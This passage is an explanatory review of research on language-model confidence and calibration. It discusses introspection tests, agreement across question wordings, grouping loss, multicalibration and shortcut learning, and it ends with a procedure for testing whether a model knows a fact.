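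Other evidence came from models that detected when researchers had injected a concept into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "Nothing matters except sushi". Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of the trials with a real one and in 49% of the trials with a manipulated prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was allowed to choose between the two explanations, and in one version of the test it labelled 40% of real injections correctly and attributed 38% to prompt manipulation. Both models seem to detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

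Singh and colleagues' argument applies to the abstention study, though they don't discuss it. If changing a representation changes behaviour, the representation has an effect, but the model doesn't necessarily monitor it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds some level would give accurate reports without any self-monitoring. A rule that selects "abstain" when no answer stands out wouldn't need self-monitoring either.

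The abstention study partly answers this objection. Its verbal ratings carried information that the answer probabilities lacked, and its researchers controlled for cues in the question. They also found almost no trace of either kind of confidence in Gemma's activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, so a familiar-sounding question can't be the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues list use in calibration, hedging or control as stronger evidence of self-monitoring, and abstention is a form of control. However, the control for topic and wording captured only 23% of the variation between questions, and the options are part of the input too. The abstention researchers concede that their results are consistent with a second-order signal but don't establish one.

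Singh and colleagues are sceptical, but they don't claim that models lack self-monitoring, and they leave aside models trained specifically for such tasks. They also have no direct test for their second condition, and accept that a model could pass their three-way test without meeting it. Behaviour alone may therefore be unable to settle whether models monitor themselves.

The first condition is easier to check, and the study of the ten trained models could have tested it by training one model to predict another's accuracy. If that model predicted the other's accuracy as well as the other did itself, the confidence would need no inside information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) made a similar comparison for linguistic judgments. Models' reports matched their own probabilities no better than would be expected from the general similarity between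 models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed across models and tasks.

If a model is meant to decline when it is likely to be wrong, whether the signal detects errors matters more than whether it counts as self-monitoring. The abstention study's results support the sceptics on error detection. Gemma's internal activity just before its answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the researchers found no sign that abstention drew on any knowledge of correctness beyond the two measures of confidence.

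## What confidence can show about what a model knows

If a model is asked where Einstein died and answers "Princeton" with a confidence of 0.9, a tester can conclude that it knows the fact only under three conditions. First, answers given with that confidence must be right about 90% of the time. Second, that rate, which describes a group of answers, must also apply to this one. Third, the answer must come from a stored fact, not from a guess or a rule of thumb that happened to work. To conclude from low confidence that the model lacks the fact, the tester must also assume that the model would have produced the fact if it had it.

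### Four cases behind an answer

Suppose a tester asks the Einstein question in five wordings, starting with the original. The answers could look like this:

| Case | Answers to the five wordings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Known and produced | Princeton five times | 1 |
| Known but missed with this wording | Berlin, Princeton, Princeton, Princeton, Berlin | 0.4 |
| Unknown and doubted | Berlin, Vienna, Zurich, Bern, Munich | 0.2 |
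| Wrong but held confidently | Berlin five times | 1 |

Agreement here is the share of wordings that give the same answer as the original. It is 1 both when the model knows the fact and when it gives the same wrong answer to every wording. It also barely separates a fact the model has stored but missed from one it doesn't know, since 0.4 and 0.2 differ by one answer out of five. The answers themselves are more informative. If Princeton recurs under other wordings, the model has probably stored something about it, while five different cities suggest guessing.

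The probability of the original answer has the same weakness, because "Berlin" can have a high probability whether or not it is right. Stated confidence separates the four cases least. The small models in Shen's tests stated high confidence regardless of their accuracy, so all four would look much alike.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several signals detect confident errors. The study took 15 samples per question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and separated errors repeated in every sample from errors that varied. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ. The classifiers took the models' internal states as input, and each was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

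| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier, with a second model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Agreement was among the best signals for detecting errors that vary, but it was useless for errors that repeat. The second result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected repeating errors for perfect agreement, so no correct answer could score higher. Answer probability and P(True) also did worse on repeating errors, which is better evidence that these errors are hard to detect, because neither measure was used to select them. On SciQ, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeating ones, so repeating errors made up a larger share of the total. A second model helps because it usually makes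 different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B made consistently.

A confident error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong under a different, harmless prompt. Models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model and setting. To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted their internal activity in a direction that favours right answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of those made without it. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error at the group level, but most errors of both kinds remained, so the method can't tell which kind an individual error is.

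### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

Strong models often fail to recall facts they have learned. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the original text that preceded them. On a stricter test that included reverse questions, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced this to 11% or 12%.

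Wording had little effect on those averages. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between questions close to the source text and more natural ones. Rewording may still change whether a model recalls an individual fact, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when asked the direct question and 74% when asked the reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when the right answer appeared among several options. A tester who only rewords "Where did Albert Einstein die?" would therefore miss failures that appear with "Which physicist died in Princeton in 1955?"

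Gemini 3 Pro also often failed to recall obscure facts it had stored. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages but directly recalled only 63% of those. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% of the facts and directly recalled 85% of those. The study didn't measure confidence, but if the model was unsure about the obscure facts it missed, a tester who took low confidence to mean the model hadn't stored a fact would usually have been wrong.

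*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by comparing several answers to a question. It defines knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. Suppose a model ranks five answers in the order Princeton, Berlin, "Princeton, New Jersey", Zurich, Bern, and both Princeton answers are right. Of the six pairs, only Berlin and "Princeton, New Jersey" are in the wrong order, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. This is the AUROC for a single question, which depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a model could know every fact in this sense and still be badly calibrated.

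A confidence score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier that reads its internal states. In one study of about 1,700 questions, the classifier revealed 40% more knowledge on average than the best output score, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced the right answer once in 1,000 samples. Neither sampling nor agreement between samples could have revealed that the model knew those answers. The study used only one wording per question, so the model might have produced some of them if the questions had been worded differently.

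### Why calibration cannot certify a single fact

Every answer belongs to many groups. The model in the earlier example reports 0.8 confidence for each of its answers about 100 capitals and 100 places of death, and gets 95 capitals and 65 places of death right. Its answer about where Einstein died belongs to the full set of 200 answers, which has 80% accuracy, and to the places of death, which have 65%. It also belongs to the places of death of famous physicists, where accuracy might be 90%. All three rates are correct for their groups, and a tester can keep dividing the groups until each holds one answer, which is either right or wrong.

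Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use a version of the Brier score that makes this problem measurable:

Brier = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss is the average squared difference between the accuracy at a confidence level and the true chance that each answer at that level is right. If the two subjects in the example are the only source of variation, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the irreducible loss is 0.1375, for a total of 0.16. Ordinary recalibration does not reduce the grouping loss, because it moves all answers at 0.8 to the same new value.

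Chen and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the birth years of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by agreement between samples. Confidence was close to accuracy overall and for Americans and French people, but calibration was very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. It was also worse for less well-known people. The estimated grouping loss was only 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. That estimate is a lower bound, and a loss averaged over everyone can be small even if it is large for a few groups.

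The same thing happens with school and university subjects. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) found an ECE of 0.02 for five MMLU subjects combined, but each subject had a higher error on its own, up to about 0.07 for virology. Part of such a gap is noise from small samples, but the paper reports the same pattern on a larger dataset. The researchers also used pooled data to choose a confidence threshold that would make Google's PaLM 2 at least 90% accurate on the answers it kept. The model reached that target in only 64% of the test sets, which mixed the subjects in different proportions. When a second model adjusted the threshold after seeing 20 unlabelled questions from each set, PaLM 2 reached the target in 85% of them, but somewhat more correct answers were discarded.

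A tester may not know which groups of questions to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for them automatically. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), then train a small network to place questions so that nearby ones have similar differences. Averaging the differences of nearby questions shows where the model is overconfident or underconfident. A penalty prevents the network from isolating single questions, which would only fit noise.

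One study compared calibration error in different regions of the data with the overall error, using 12 base models and four datasets (three exams and one set of human preferences between replies). In 18 of the 48 combinations, the error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. These regions held 41% of the test questions on average. Temperature scaling reduced the overall error but often made calibration worse where it had been good. In the other 30 combinations the gap was smaller, so a low overall error isn't always misleading.

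### Calibrating within groups

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. A common algorithm finds the group and confidence level where the share of all answers, multiplied by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, is largest. It replaces the confidence of those answers with their accuracy, then repeats. Each step lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly that product.

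Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that correcting a model's confidence by topic may not be enough. After they did this for Qwen3 8B, new computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% had a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, a close match. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. The percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a 40-point gap is too large to be explained by chance.

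They then added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expresses doubt or revises an earlier claim. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from the two datasets closest to factual recall:

| Correction | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the simplest correction, which needs labelled questions but no groups. Grouping the questions by topic or by reasoning each helped further. All of these corrections worked best on the dataset that supplied the labels. Grouping by reasoning also requires a model that writes out its reasoning.

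### Good calibration from a bad rule

Even good calibration within a subject doesn't show that right answers come from knowledge. A model might again answer "French" to every question about people's native language, this time with 60% confidence. If French is right for 60% of the people, the model is perfectly calibrated on this relation, even though its answers use no information about any of them. On a list where only 10% are native French speakers, the same confidence would be 50 percentage points too high.

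Research on shortcut learning studies such rules. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz trained five models, including BERT, on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the words that most influenced it were also among those most strongly tied to the predicted label in the data. One model classified "What do bats eat?" as a request for a description, although the correct label was "entity".

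Bihani and Rayz conclude that better calibrated models tend to rely on shortcuts more, but their results don't show a simple relationship. On AG News, a news topic classification task, 92% to 97% of predictions relied on shortcuts, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01. Shortcuts were about as common for hate speech (92% to 95%), but the ECE was 0.36 to 0.48. They explain that the shortcuts led to right answers on AG News and wrong ones on hate speech. ECE therefore reflected whether the shortcuts worked on the test data, not whether the model used them.

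Some of these shortcuts are also reasonable, since "president" is a fair clue that an article is about world news. The study is about classification rather than recall, but its main point applies to both. A model can have a low calibration error while using a rule that will fail on other data. An AUROC of 0.5 would expose the model that always answers "French", but a model with a subtler rule, such as guessing a person's native language from their name, could score well on both calibration error and AUROC.

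### Counting high confidence as knowledge

Suppose a tester asks a model about 1,000 facts and counts a fact as known if the model's confidence in its answer is at least 0.8. The model is that confident in 400 answers, of which 340 are right. Of the other 600 answers, 150 are right. The tester's list of known facts then includes 60 wrong answers and leaves out 150 right ones.

The result depends on the threshold. The rows for 0.95 and 0.5 assume one plausible way in which the same answers could be distributed:

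| Threshold | Counted as known | Errors included | Right answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 60 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 170 | 60 |
| None | 1,000 | 510 | 0 |

The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If leaving out a right answer and including an error each count as 1, the totals from the top row down are 310, 210, 230 and 510, so 0.8 is best. If including an error counts as 5 instead, as it might for a medical reference, the totals are 350, 450, 910 and 2,550, and 0.95 is best. If leaving out a right answer counts as 2 and including an error counts as 1, the totals are 610, 360, 290 and 510, and 0.5 is best.

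A general rule follows. Let c be the cost of including an error, relative to the cost of leaving out a right answer. Including a group of answers with accuracy a costs c(1 − a) per answer, and leaving it out costs a. The tester should include the group if

a > c / (1 + c)

With c = 5, the group needs an accuracy above 83%. If confidence is calibrated, the tester can use 0.83 as the threshold. Otherwise, the tester needs labelled questions to find which threshold corresponds to that accuracy.

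A tester can estimate how many answers are right without setting a threshold. If confidence is calibrated over the 1,000 questions, the confidences add up to about 490, the number of right answers. This total doesn't measure how many facts the model knows, because some of the 490 may be lucky guesses, and the model may have stored the facts needed to answer some of the 510 questions it got wrong.

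### A testing procedure

These problems suggest a procedure for testing a model on one subject:

1. **Write several wordings and have a person check that they keep the meaning.** Where a fact allows it, include a question in the reverse direction.
2. **Set aside labelled questions from the same subject.** Use one part to fit the temperature or threshold and another to measure the result. If accuracy in a confidence band is 85%, 200 answers give it a standard error of 2.5 points, while 20 give 8 points.
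3. **Report accuracy, calibration and AUROC for both the original and the combined answer.** A reader who sees only the combined result can't tell whether combining the wordings cost accuracy.
4. **Break the results down by relation and by how well known the subjects are,** with the number of questions in each group, so that readers can allow for chance.
5. **Check confident errors another way.** A second model can flag some of them. Supplying the original context, or letting the model reason first, can show whether it had stored the right answer.
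6. **Recalibrate whenever the model, the prompt or the subject changes.** A correction fitted to trivia may not suit medicine, and a new version of a model may have a different confidence scale.

A tester can judge more reliably which facts a model knows by checking its answers to several wordings of each question against an answer key than by using confidence alone. Correct answers that stay the same across wordings are the most likely to reflect knowledge, while correct answers that change with the wording may be guesses. Wrong answers, whether stable or not, need further checks before the tester can conclude that the model lacks the fact.

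### The case for and against relying on confidence

Confidence is most useful for deciding which answers to check. Kissling and colleagues discarded all answers from Gemma 7B with an average confidence below 0.1, which removed less than 30% of the answers and raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points. This filtering doesn't require knowing the right answers, whereas a person would have to look up every fact to get the same improvement by hand. A confidence value such as 0.8 has no fixed meaning across measures. The 0.1 threshold was effective for this measure but would discard almost nothing if applied to many models' stated confidence.

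The main argument against relying on confidence is that it is high for errors the model has learned thoroughly and can be low for facts the model has stored but can't easily recall, which are the two cases that matter most when testing knowledge. Training may not fix the first problem, since on unfamiliar topics the trained confidence of Yax and colleagues' models followed the consistency of their answers. Calibration also requires labelled questions from the right subject, and a tester who has those can grade the answers directly.

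That last objection is strong for a benchmark with a complete answer key but weak for most practical uses, where the labelled questions are a small sample of those the model will face. In those uses, a confidence score calibrated on the sample can support a claim such as "about 85% of the model's confident answers in this subject are right", but not the claim that the model knows where Einstein died. To establish that, the tester has to ask the question in several ways and look up the answer.
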